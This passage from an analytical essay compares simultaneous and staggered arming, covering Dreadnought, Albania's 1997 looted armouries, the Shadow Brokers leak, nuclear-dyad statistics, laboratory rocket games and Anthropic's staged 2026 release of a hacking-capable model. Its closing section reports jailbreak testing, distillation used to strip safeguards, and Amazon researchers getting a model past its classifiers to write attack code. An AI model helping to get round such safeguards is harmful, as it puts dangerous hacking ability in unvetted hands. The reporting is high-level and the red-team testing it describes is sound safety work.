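| Native North America | Varied by region, and new gaps kept opening | At least by nations that tried to cut off their rivals' suppliers | Low against less well-armed neighbours | Predatory raids that ebbed with parity, but continuing violence | Predation |
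| American nuclear monopoly | About 4 years | Yes, but officials expected it to take several years longer | Very high | No preventive war | High costs and a distant threat can restrain the leader |
| Israel and Egypt in 1967 | Israel was well ahead, and Egypt never got the bomb | Yes | Uncertain beforehand, and heavy for the losers | War before either side had a usable lead, on Bas and Coe's account | Fear of prevention leading to preemption, if the nuclear reading is right |

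The shortest completed gap in the table, the American nuclear monopoly, was the peaceful one. This is consistent with the model's result that a monopoly grows more dangerous as its expected end comes closer, because the Americans did not expect theirs to end so soon. They also faced a rival that could overrun their allies without nuclear weapons. The victims of the early musket raids had no comparable way to hurt the attackers, and often fled at the first shots.

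The two gun cases show a danger that the comparison of preventive motives misses. When the better-armed side can attack with little risk and seize something valuable, a gap in weapons is dangerous as soon as it opens, whether or not anyone expects it to close. Giving every tribe muskets in 1818 would have left old grievances in place, and perhaps many wars, but Ngāpuhi would have found far fewer people they could terrify with four guns.

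## What happened when many actors were armed almost at once?

Cases in which many rivals received the same weapon on the same day are hard to find. Three episodes come fairly close, although somebody had a head start in each. In 1906, a new British battleship reduced the value of every navy's older ones. In 1997, crowds in Albania emptied the army's weapon stores. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and anyone could copy them.

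### HMS Dreadnought and the fresh start

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, a typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns and a top speed of 15 to 18 knots. Dreadnought had ten such guns and could sustain almost 21 knots. Britain had the most to lose from making older ships obsolete because it owned the most. In *The Race with No Finish Line*, Skold (2023) counts, for 1898, 39 first-class British capital ships (a navy's largest warships) and 8 German ones.

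Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, argues that the new design wiped out this advantage and gave Germany a chance to challenge Britain more strongly. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval building programme, wanted two ships for every three British ones, a ratio that many strategists thought gave the smaller fleet an even chance in battle. If both countries had added four ships a year to their 1898 fleets and scrapped none, Germany would have needed thirteen and a half years to reach that ratio. If only the new type counted, and both built at the same pace from late 1907, Germany would have needed a year and a half.

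| Date | Britain | Germany | Ships counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 39 | 8 | First-class capital ships of the older types |
| Late 1907 | 9 | 4 | New type, built or building |
| End of 1908 | 10 | 9 | New type, built or building |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 | New type, completed |
| August 1914 | 45 | 26 | New type, built or building |

As the table shows, Germany almost caught up with Britain in 1908. It had raised its building rate to four ships a year, while Britain's Liberal government, which wanted the money for social programmes, had cut its own from four to three and then to two. The British public panicked, and in 1909 the government authorised up to eight new ships in a single year. By 1914, Britain again had a comfortable lead on most counts. Skold, who counts only the ships that ranked as first-class in a given year, puts that lead at just under three to two, which would mean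 that Tirpitz had reached his target. Even so, the German fleet spent most of the war in port.

Skold argues that Britain kept its advantage over its rivals after Dreadnought, with a brief technical lead and a lasting financial one. British yards finished Dreadnought in about a year, while German yards took 42 months to build a battleship, or 35 in a rush. The new design added £181,000 to the cost of a ship in Britain and about £350,000 in Germany, which also had to widen the canal between its two coasts before the new ships could pass through. The building times somewhat overstate Britain's lead, because Dreadnought's builders used guns and turrets made for other ships. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, gives two years as the normal British building time. Skold is still right on the main point, that the new design devalued the ships Britain already had but not the shipyards and tax revenue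 that let it build more.

The dreadnought case is also not fully simultaneous. All navies' old ships lost value at the same time, but the navies acquired dreadnoughts one after another. Germany completed its first about three years after Britain, and the United States completed its first in early 1910. Brazil changed its naval plans to order three, which set off a race with Argentina and Chile.

### Did the new ship cause the naval race?

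The Anglo-German naval rivalry began before Dreadnought, though the ship may have made it faster and more expensive. Germany had already passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet aimed at Britain. Historians disagree about when Britain began to respond. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906, and the open race took shape only with the German law of 1908 and the British panic of 1909. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, argues that British naval intelligence was already assessing the German danger at the start of the century.

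Ross discusses the historian John Brooks's argument that Britain should have kept improving its older type of battleship and relied on its superior shipyards to answer any foreign innovation. Brooks thinks that by introducing a new type first, Britain forced Germany to respond. Ross replies that Brooks overlooks the ship's purpose. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, meant it as a step towards the battlecruiser, a faster and more lightly armoured type that he hoped would replace battleships altogether. That explains Fisher's decision but does not show that it was wise. A better defence is that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning ships with only heavy guns, an idea an Italian engineer had published in 1903. Britain could probably have delayed the change by a few years but not prevented it.

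Britain had a motive to attack Germany before it could lose its naval lead. Skold reports that Fisher was willing to destroy the German fleet before it grew too strong. Many Germans feared such an attack, and remembered how the Royal Navy had destroyed the Danish fleet at Copenhagen during the Napoleonic Wars. But Britain outbuilt Germany instead of attacking, and settled its main colonial disputes with France and Russia.

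1914-1918-online's article on the race concludes that it did not cause the decision for war in 1914, because Britain had effectively won the race years earlier, but that it left both countries more hostile and distrustful. Skold similarly thinks the race helped create the conditions in which Britain joined the war.

### Albania's open armouries

In late 1996, fraudulent investment schemes began to collapse in Albania, and many people lost their savings. Protests grew into a revolt against President Sali Berisha, and in March 1997 people broke into military depots across the country. The former communist government had stocked these depots to arm the population against an invasion, and had given ordinary people regular military training.

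GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, lists 549,775 weapons, about 839 million rounds of ammunition and 16 million explosive items looted in Albania. StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2000) gives a similar figure of about 600,000 weapons, though totals as exact as GICHD's are surprising for a period of chaos. Albania had a little over three million people, so the looters took roughly one weapon for every six inhabitants, and about 1,500 rounds per weapon.

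About 2,000 people died in the upheaval that year, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1998* (1998). That total includes people killed by government forces and in the general disorder, so it is not a count of deaths from looted guns. *Albania* (1997), a September report from Tirana by the news agency AIM, mentions "thousands" of deaths but gives no exact figure. Even if a different looted weapon had caused each of the 2,000 deaths, more than 99% of the looted weapons would have killed nobody that year.

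The arming was partly organised and unequal. GICHD mentions criminal gangs among the looters. Human Rights Watch reports that the ruling party armed its supporters and that the government ordered the army and secret police to put down the revolt. A family with one rifle might have been able to protect its home, but it could not keep a gang off the roads. In May, Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997) described banditry and organised crime as widespread. By then, about 20,000 people had fled to Greece and 13,000 to Italy.

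Order returned mainly through politics. Berisha agreed to share power with the opposition Socialists, an Italian-led international force arrived in April to protect aid deliveries, and Berisha then lost an election that foreign observers monitored. Disarmament came much later and was never complete. StrategyPage reported in 2000 that the authorities had recovered only about a fifth of the weapons, which would leave some 440,000 missing. From 2002 to 2003, the United Nations helped run a $3.4 million collection programme. BICC's *An assessment of the UNDP Albania SALW Control project* (2003) judged that the programme had met its aims. In a later article, Taylor puts the share of weapons returned at 40% and notes that gun deaths were falling.

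Albania became much safer while most of the looted guns were still missing. This suggests that the collapse of the state caused more of the violence of 1997 than the number of guns did, although the guns made that collapse deadlier and harder to reverse. The guns also did lasting harm. Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* reports that criminals are believed to have used guns from the old arsenals in the vast majority of organised-crime killings since 1997, though there are no official statistics.

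Some of the weapons, though it is uncertain how many, probably reached neighbouring Kosovo, where ethnic Albanian rebels fought Serbian forces in 1998 and 1999. Small Arms Survey (2005) examined how Albanian gun culture contributed to that war and concluded that gun cultures do not automatically lead to armed conflict, because political and economic conditions also matter. The looting may therefore have helped arm a rebellion that already had its own causes. The case also shows how a capability that many people in one country gain at once can spread later, and unevenly, to a neighbouring country.

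### The Shadow Brokers leak

EternalBlue, the best-known of the leaked tools, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing system to let an intruder take control of a computer over a network. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* relays a Washington Post report that the NSA used the tool for five years to gather a great deal of intelligence. One former official said that if a target had discovered the tool and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

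| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

The NSA warned Microsoft about the theft but did not tell the public. In January the Shadow Brokers had posted screenshots showing that they had the tools, and in February Microsoft cancelled its monthly updates. Russo, of Indiana University, infers from this sequence that the screenshots prompted the patch, which is plausible but unproven. The group published the tools after failing to find a buyer at auction. This made them available to every criminal and government, instead of giving one more actor a secret weapon, but it also let defenders study them.

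The tools spread gradually, and publication was the last step. The NSA had a lead of several years, and a Chinese hacking group had reportedly used EternalBlue since March 2016. After the leak, people still needed time and skill to turn the tools into an attack. Before WannaCry appeared, attackers had used one of the tools to infect more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries, according to Check Point's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

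WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom to restore them. The security firm mnemonic (2017) explained that it spread by itself within local networks and across the internet, so nobody had to open an infected email. Its victims included British hospitals, which had to cancel appointments and operations. A researcher stopped the first wave by triggering a kill switch in the code, but the security company Tripwire warned that anyone could easily restart the attack without one. NotPetya first struck companies in Ukraine and then spread around the world. The White House later estimated its damage at more than $10 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers EternalPulsar malware*, the two attacks used only some of the leaked tools. Fortune's *A Group Linked to Leaking NSA Spying Tools Is Making Another Threat* (2017) reported that the Shadow Brokers planned to start selling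 more code in June.

### Why the patch was not enough

Many users could not update their systems, as Check Point notes, so the patch did not protect them. A hospital, for instance, may run a scanner on old software that it cannot change without retesting the machine. Tripwire adds that Microsoft had written fixes for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported, but had not released them to the public when WannaCry struck. Secrecy may have caused further delay, because the NSA had not told the public about the theft, and computer owners did not know in March that a working attack would soon be freely available.

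NotPetya also harmed some owners who had installed the patch. It could steal passwords from one infected computer and use them to enter others on the same network, including those with the patch, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole company.

The early patch gave defenders a month's head start, which helped those who used it. Without the patch, every computer with the flaw would have been open to attack on the day of the leak, and Microsoft would have had to write its fix while attackers were already at work. Nobody can count the attacks the patch prevented, because they left no trace.

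The leak also made attackers harder to identify, because the use of EternalBlue no longer narrowed the suspects to a few groups. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, more than seven months after each attack.

### How the three cases differ

| | Dreadnought | Albania | Shadow Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
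| Who gained | Governments that could build or buy battleships | Households, gangs and political supporters | Anyone with the skill to use the tools |
| Who had a head start | Britain, by about three years | Government forces and whoever reached the stores first | The NSA, by about five years |
| Existing institutions | Working governments, budgets and diplomacy | A state that collapsed as the guns spread | Software and security firms that could not make owners update |
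| Speed of defence | Rivals could match new ships over several years | A new government within months, but incomplete disarmament | A patch before the leak, but slow installation |
| Identifying attackers | Easy | Often difficult amid general disorder | Possible for some attacks, but it took months |

Governments had the most time to respond to battleships, because each took years to build and rivals could count them in the shipyards. Britain could therefore recover from its mistake of 1908 before Germany was able to exploit it. Albanians had no such time, and the police who might have protected them had lost control. Computer owners had a defence available in advance, but no authority could make them all use it.

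Equal arms may have helped end the Musket Wars by deterring attacks, but this effect is hard to find in either of the two faster cases. Most of the looted guns in Albania went unused, perhaps partly because their owners feared one another, yet gangs still robbed people in a country full of rifles. The makers of WannaCry had little to fear from victims who had the same tools, since a hospital cannot defend itself by hacking back at an unknown attacker. Both cases give reason to doubt that mutual deterrence can work among large numbers of anonymous people, although it also failed among governments in 1914.

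### What these cases cannot prove

None of the cases shows what would have happened if the same actors had gained the same capability one after another. If Albanians had looted the armouries region by region over several years, the first armed groups might have preyed on the others, as Ngāpuhi did in New Zealand, or the government might have had time to guard the remaining stores. The 1997 death toll doesn't show which is more likely, especially since the government collapsed within the same few weeks that people looted the guns.

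The cases are also famous because something dramatic followed. Thieves may have emptied other arms depots, and hackers may have leaked other tools, without much harm. Choosing cases for their consequences will make sudden arming look more dangerous than it is. But these cases also provide little evidence about the worst possibilities, because none of the three capabilities allowed a small group to kill millions of people.

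Even a random sample of three cases would prove little. If simultaneous arming led to war 63% of the time, about one such sample in twenty would still include no wars.

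## What do statistics and laboratory games show?

Researchers who want more than a handful of cases often study pairs of countries. Each pair provides one observation per year, called a pair-year. Researchers compare how often disputes or wars occur in different kinds of pair, such as those in which neither, one or both countries have nuclear weapons.

### A number in the millions

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was far less likely, although the two took more risks in minor disputes. If this is right, it supports Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's argument that the dangerous stage is when only one side has the weapons, and so favours actors gaining power at the same time.

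However, the estimated effect is implausibly large. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, gives Rauchhaus's 95% confidence interval, in which pairs of non-nuclear states were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as pairs of nuclear states. The data contained no war between two nuclear states, so a standard regression fits best when it assigns such a war zero probability. The best estimate of the effect is therefore infinite, and any finite number the software reports means little.

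Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used more suitable methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, or significantly more or less belligerent at lower levels of conflict. According to Steward, the estimate for war depends on how one classifies the Kargil War, which India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999. That classification depends on only about a hundred battle deaths. If Kargil doesn't count as a war, the odds of war for non-nuclear pairs were 1.6 times those for nuclear pairs, with an interval from 0.09 to 30. If it does count, the odds for non-nuclear pairs were about half those for nuclear pairs, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.

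These intervals are so wide because there is little to observe. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015, unpublished draft) counts 624 pair-years between 1950 and 1992 in which both states had nuclear weapons. None of these pairs fought a war with each other, but if every pair had a 0.48% chance of war each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no wars. For comparison, only about 0.5% of all pair-years contain a militarised dispute of any kind (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021, *No paradox here?*). The absence of war between nuclear states is therefore weak statistical evidence that they fight less than other states do.

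Bailo and Goldsmith also object that both earlier studies compared nuclear pairs with every other pair in the world. Few people would expect Tanzania and Turkey to fight, with or without nuclear weapons, and thousands of such pairs make the non-nuclear world look misleadingly peaceful. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, where 0 means no dispute, pairs average 0.01 when neither state is nuclear, 0.04 when one is and 0.25 when both are. But these averages mostly reflect which states acquired the weapons, since 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs, including Britain and France, had no conflict, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54.

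The evidence that the unequal stage is dangerous is also shaky. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, and suggested that nuclear states expand their interests. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh, 2023) reanalysed their data, allowing for differences between pairs, and found that this emboldening effect was not robust. A more robust finding was that other states were less likely to start disputes with nuclear states.

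### How minor conflict can grow while major war becomes rarer

Secure nuclear forces may make smaller conflicts more attractive, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Suppose a limited attack is worth 2 to the attacker if it stays limited and −100 if it leads to nuclear war. If 5% of such attacks escalate, attacking is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1 on average, so the state holds back. If better-protected forces reduce the chance of escalation to 1%, attacking is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 and becomes tempting.

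Kroenig and Trager tested this idea on their 624 pair-years. These contained 46 militarised disputes, a category that ranges from threats of force to war. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Disputes occurred in 10% of stable pair-years and 4% of unstable ones. After adjusting for trade, distance, democracy and conventional strength, they estimated that stability raised the probability of a dispute by about 950%.

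That figure is an increase from a very low starting risk. For a pair with average values on everything else, the predicted yearly chance of a dispute rises from about 0.05% if the pair is unstable to 0.5% if it is stable. The 95% intervals run from almost zero to 0.4% for unstable pairs and to 3.4% for stable ones, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When Kroenig and Trager allowed for how likely each pair was to become stable, the estimated rise fell to roughly 400%.

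The measure of stability is crude too. It records whether a state's weapons can reach the enemy, but not whether they would survive a first strike, which was Wohlstetter's main concern. Kroenig and Trager got similar results with measures based on the number of warheads and types of delivery system, but these don't measure survival directly either.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, since states that expect disputes have more reason to build forces that can reach each other. Kroenig and Trager repeated the analysis without the superpowers or India and Pakistan, the pairs most likely to have armed against each other, and the association remained. Reverse causation is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, but it can't be ruled out.

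Even if stability encourages disputes, it may still lower the risk of nuclear war. Judging by the raw rates alone, stable pairs have two and a half times as many disputes as other pairs, so their total risk is lower only if each dispute is less than 40% as likely to turn nuclear. Secure forces might well reduce the risk per dispute that much, but none of these studies can measure the reduction, because no dispute between nuclear states has led to nuclear war.

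Bailo and Goldsmith asked what would have happened in three rivalries if both sides had not acquired nuclear weapons. They compared each rivalry with a weighted mix of other pairs of countries with a similar earlier record of conflict. India and Pakistan had more conflict than their comparison group after both had nuclear weapons. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although few years of data were available after North Korea's first nuclear test.

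India and Pakistan are also the closest case in these data to rivals gaining nuclear weapons at the same time. Bailo and Goldsmith date India's capability to 1988 and Pakistan's to 1990. Both countries tested weapons in 1998 and fought the Kargil War within about a year. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, an essay on India's approach, lists further crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, none of which became a full-scale war. This pattern fits the paradox, but the short gap between the two countries gaining the weapon may not have caused it. An insurgency in Kashmir, which Bailo and Goldsmith date to 1987, began before either country had the weapon.

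The paradox may also be the wrong explanation for this rivalry. Bailo and Goldsmith draw on a 2015 model by Robert Powell in which a weaker state that cares more about the dispute gains from the danger of escalation. Pakistan has less than a fifth of India's overall capabilities, and India could win a large conventional war. But India may hold back if such a war might turn nuclear, which gives Pakistan room for limited attacks. In Kroenig and Trager's account, by contrast, limited war is attractive because it is unlikely to escalate.

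Nuclear rivals can also fight each other indirectly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, and find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. Counts of direct clashes can miss cases such as Soviet support for North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Studies that rely only on those counts may therefore understate the danger when both rivals have nuclear weapons, especially the danger to the countries where they fight indirectly.

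### A record of who adopted which weapon when

So few states have acquired nuclear weapons that comparing the orders in which they did so is almost hopeless. Conventional weapons offer many more cases. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) presents a dataset of when states worldwide adopted 31 technologies, from muskets to armed drones. Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender compiled it for the Correlates of War Project, which collects data on international conflict. The results below come from an earlier draft, *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025), which covers 29 technologies.

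Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up once a weapon has proved effective, and then levels off. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle, which soldiers could reload lying down, but only a few of its allies had copied it before Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 all but a few states had it. A technology can therefore reach states one at a time at first and then reach many at almost the same time.

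Hariri and Wingender also examined 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. States that started a war won about 89% of the time if they had more advanced arms than their target and 50% if they had less advanced arms, counting a draw as half a win. This is consistent with the predation seen in the two gun cases. But the sample leaves out cases where a state with better arms left its neighbours alone, so it cannot show that a gap in arms makes war more likely.

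To compare rivals that gain a weapon at about the same time with rivals that gain it one after another, a researcher could measure how many years passed between the first and last adoption of each weapon in groups of neighbouring rivals. The Correlates of War Project's *Data Sets* include a record of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2014, which the researcher could use to check whether groups that adopted a weapon within two years had more disputes than groups that took ten. Both kinds of group should be studied for the same number of years, starting before any member has the weapon, so that the comparison includes any early preventive wars.

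Some states only appear to have adopted a technology together. Without other information, Hariri and Wingender assumed that every state that became independent after 1990 already had assault rifles. Several new states may therefore seem to have gained these rifles in the same year, when they actually inherited them from a larger state. For 4.5% of combinations of state and technology, the adoption date is known only as a range of years.

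The data also record whether a state had a weapon, but not how many it had. By that measure, Ngāpuhi's lead would have begun with their first few muskets, long before the lead made much difference. The dataset also covers only states, so it would not have included Ngāpuhi.

### Arms that cause war and arms bought for war

When war follows an arms purchase, the arms may have caused it, or the buyer may have bought them because it expected war. These explanations are especially hard to separate in research on arms imports and civil war, since a government that expects a rebellion has good reason to buy weapons first. New weapons might deter the rebels, push them to act before the government becomes stronger, or make no difference.

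Suppose that 100 governments face serious unrest and 100 do not, and that arms have no effect on the risk of civil war.

| | Risk of civil war | Import arms | Do not import arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 governments facing unrest | 30% | 80 | 20 |
| 100 calm governments | 5% | 20 | 80 |
| Civil wars expected | | 25 | 10 |

Importers have two and a half times as many civil wars as non-importers, although the weapons had no effect. A researcher who could see the unrest would compare importers and non-importers within each row and find no difference. In practice, governments know more about coming trouble than any dataset records, so it helps to find arms deliveries that changed for reasons unrelated to the buyer. For example, a supplier might cut exports to all its customers because it needs the weapons for its own war. If civil wars then became rarer among its customers than among similar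 countries with other suppliers, that would be better evidence that the arms had caused some civil wars. The researcher would still have to check that the supplier's war did not affect its customers in other ways.

Hariri and Wingender's data show the reverse effect. States that fought a war in the ten years after a weapon's invention adopted it about 2.5 years sooner than otherwise, and states with a neighbour that adopted it in those ten years did so about 3.2 years sooner. These estimates allow for lasting differences between countries and between technologies. The same bias would affect a study of clustered adoption, because rivals that expect to fight tend to arm quickly and copy each other. Weapons may therefore arrive closest together where war was already most likely, and a simple comparison would make joint arming look more dangerous than it is.

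Hariri and Wingender also studied resistance movements against autocratic governments since 1900. Where the government had less advanced arms than similar autocracies, the start of a movement raised the chance of democratisation within a year by 15 percentage points. Where its arms were more advanced, the start of a movement had little effect. An arms advantage therefore seems to help rulers survive popular opposition. This does not show that it prevents civil war, because a movement the army crushed in a week and one that fought for ten years would both count as failing to bring democracy.

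### Rockets in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can decide who starts with an advantage, so the advantage can't be the result of someone expecting a war. In a game that Abbink and de Haan published in 2014, two players earned money over several rounds, and either could strike the other at any time. The victim lost almost everything and could not strike back. Striking brought the attacker no money, yet up to 80% of participants struck, apparently out of fear.

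In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added an arms race. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend one dollar on a rocket. Striking cost 1.50 dollars. If the attacker had more rockets, the other player lost all past lottery winnings and nine tenths of future ones. If the attacker had fewer, the attacker suffered these losses instead, and if the two had equal numbers, both did. The instructions used neutral words, such as "token" for a rocket.

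Real players bought rockets and launched strikes, although players who cared only about money, and knew their rivals did too, would never do either.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Equal start, rival's rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | $2.43 |
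| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | $3.27 |

Players could buy only whole rockets, so the half-rocket head start meant that the two could never be equal. Strikes were more common after this head start than after an equal start, which suggests that parity promotes peace. But there were so few pairs that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 50 percentage points.

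In this game, a strike between equals disabled both players, so parity worked like a second-strike capability on each side. Equal numbers of real weapons don't always have that effect, as B and C showed in the five-state example. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mutual vulnerability to retaliation promotes stability than that equality alone does.

Players who started out equal often did not stay equal. In 12 of the 29 pairs with visible rockets, both players bought a rocket in every round and nobody struck. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Six of the strikes came in the second round, as soon as a rocket from the first round could be used. A lead of one round was enough for a strike, which suggests that even a short gap can be dangerous when an attack takes no preparation.

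Peace through parity was also expensive. In pairs with visible rockets and no strike, players spent an average of $10.38 out of a possible $12 each on rockets.

Pairs with a large gap in rockets were sometimes peaceful. In the version with a head start, seven of the nine pairs without a strike kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket. This resembles Chassang and Padró i Miquel's finding that clear inequality can calm both sides. But the players chose how many rockets to buy, so peaceful players may have let the gap grow.

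Hiding the rockets reduced strikes the most. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of those pairs had a strike. All three strikes in this version disabled both players, and one attacker later said the strike had been a mistake. Secrecy worked because players who attacked risked their own earnings. This suggests that it may be safer for an arms supplier not to reveal exactly how much each side received, though states are much better than students at finding out.

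In the trade version, the players could also share seven dollars each round if they agreed on a split, and a strike ended the trading. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%, even though one side still had a head start. Giving rivals something to lose may therefore help prevent attacks as much as giving them equal arms.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often states would attack. The participants were students playing for small sums, and three of those with visible rockets struck in the final round, when they had nothing left to fear. Both games also had only two players, so they cannot show whether a third would deter an attacker or join the attack.

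### Comparing orders of arrival

Most of these studies compare equal with unequal strength at a given moment. They count two nuclear states as a nuclear pair whether the states acquired the weapon two years apart or twenty. They can help us compare rivals gaining power at the same time with rivals gaining it one after another only if the risk at each stage does not depend on how the rivals reached it.

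Even on that assumption, the studies disagree. In the earlier calculation with five states arming two years apart, joint arming was safer if pairs with one armed state were more than one and a half times as dangerous as pairs with two. Rauchhaus's estimates for war easily meet that condition. Bailo and Goldsmith's raw averages for conflict of all kinds don't, since pairs with one nuclear state score about a sixth as high as pairs with two. Bell and Miller's intervals for war are too wide to show whether the condition is met. Neither Rauchhaus's estimates, which run into the millions, nor the raw averages deserve much trust, so the statistics don't yet show whether it is safer for states to arm together or one at a time.

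With a small change to Abbink and colleagues' game, experimenters could test directly whether it matters if players gain rockets together or one after the other. In one version, both players could buy rockets from the fourth round. In another, one player could start in the first round and the other in the seventh, which keeps the average starting round the same. If players also had some way to fight before the rockets arrived, telling only some pairs the starting rounds in advance would show whether foresight provokes early attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 45% versus 70%, the experimenters would need almost 60 pairs in each version, about twice as many as Abbink and colleagues used.

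## What has the release of frontier AI models in 2026 shown?

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic gave a new AI model to only a few dozen organisations because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released their leading proprietary models. It is a real case of staged access, in which selected users, such as defenders, receive a capability before others do, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

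### How AI capability spreads

Frontier models, the most capable ones available, usually run on computers the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet. A general release can therefore give every customer access on the same day. The developer can also block certain requests or switch the model off for everyone, whereas an arms supplier cannot disable a rifle it has already delivered. In a restricted release, the developer uses the same control to give selected users access first.

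A developer gives up control over who can use a model if it releases the model as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters without permission. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The best open-weight models trail the strongest proprietary ones by some months, so restricting the leading model only delays wider access to similar capabilities for a limited time.

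Distillation, a common technique, can shorten the delay. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Anthropic tries to detect and block such requests, because a competitor could release the resulting model without safeguards. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web (2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

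### Claude Mythos from April to November

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software first. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

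| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing | Eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others can use Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers can use Fable 5, and selected defenders can use Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls | Nobody can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but some early testers keep Mythos Preview |
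| 26 June | The government partly reverses its order | More than 100 US organisations can use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Fable 5 returns for customers worldwide on 1 July |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its programme for security professionals | Qualifying security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All customers can use Fable 5.2, and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

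Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model. Customers therefore gained most of the model's abilities at the same time, on 9 June, but its hacking ability was still available only to chosen defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden uses, without finding one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

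Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in US use of export controls on AI.

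The government acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if the finding is correct, the order withheld an ability that people could already get elsewhere. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

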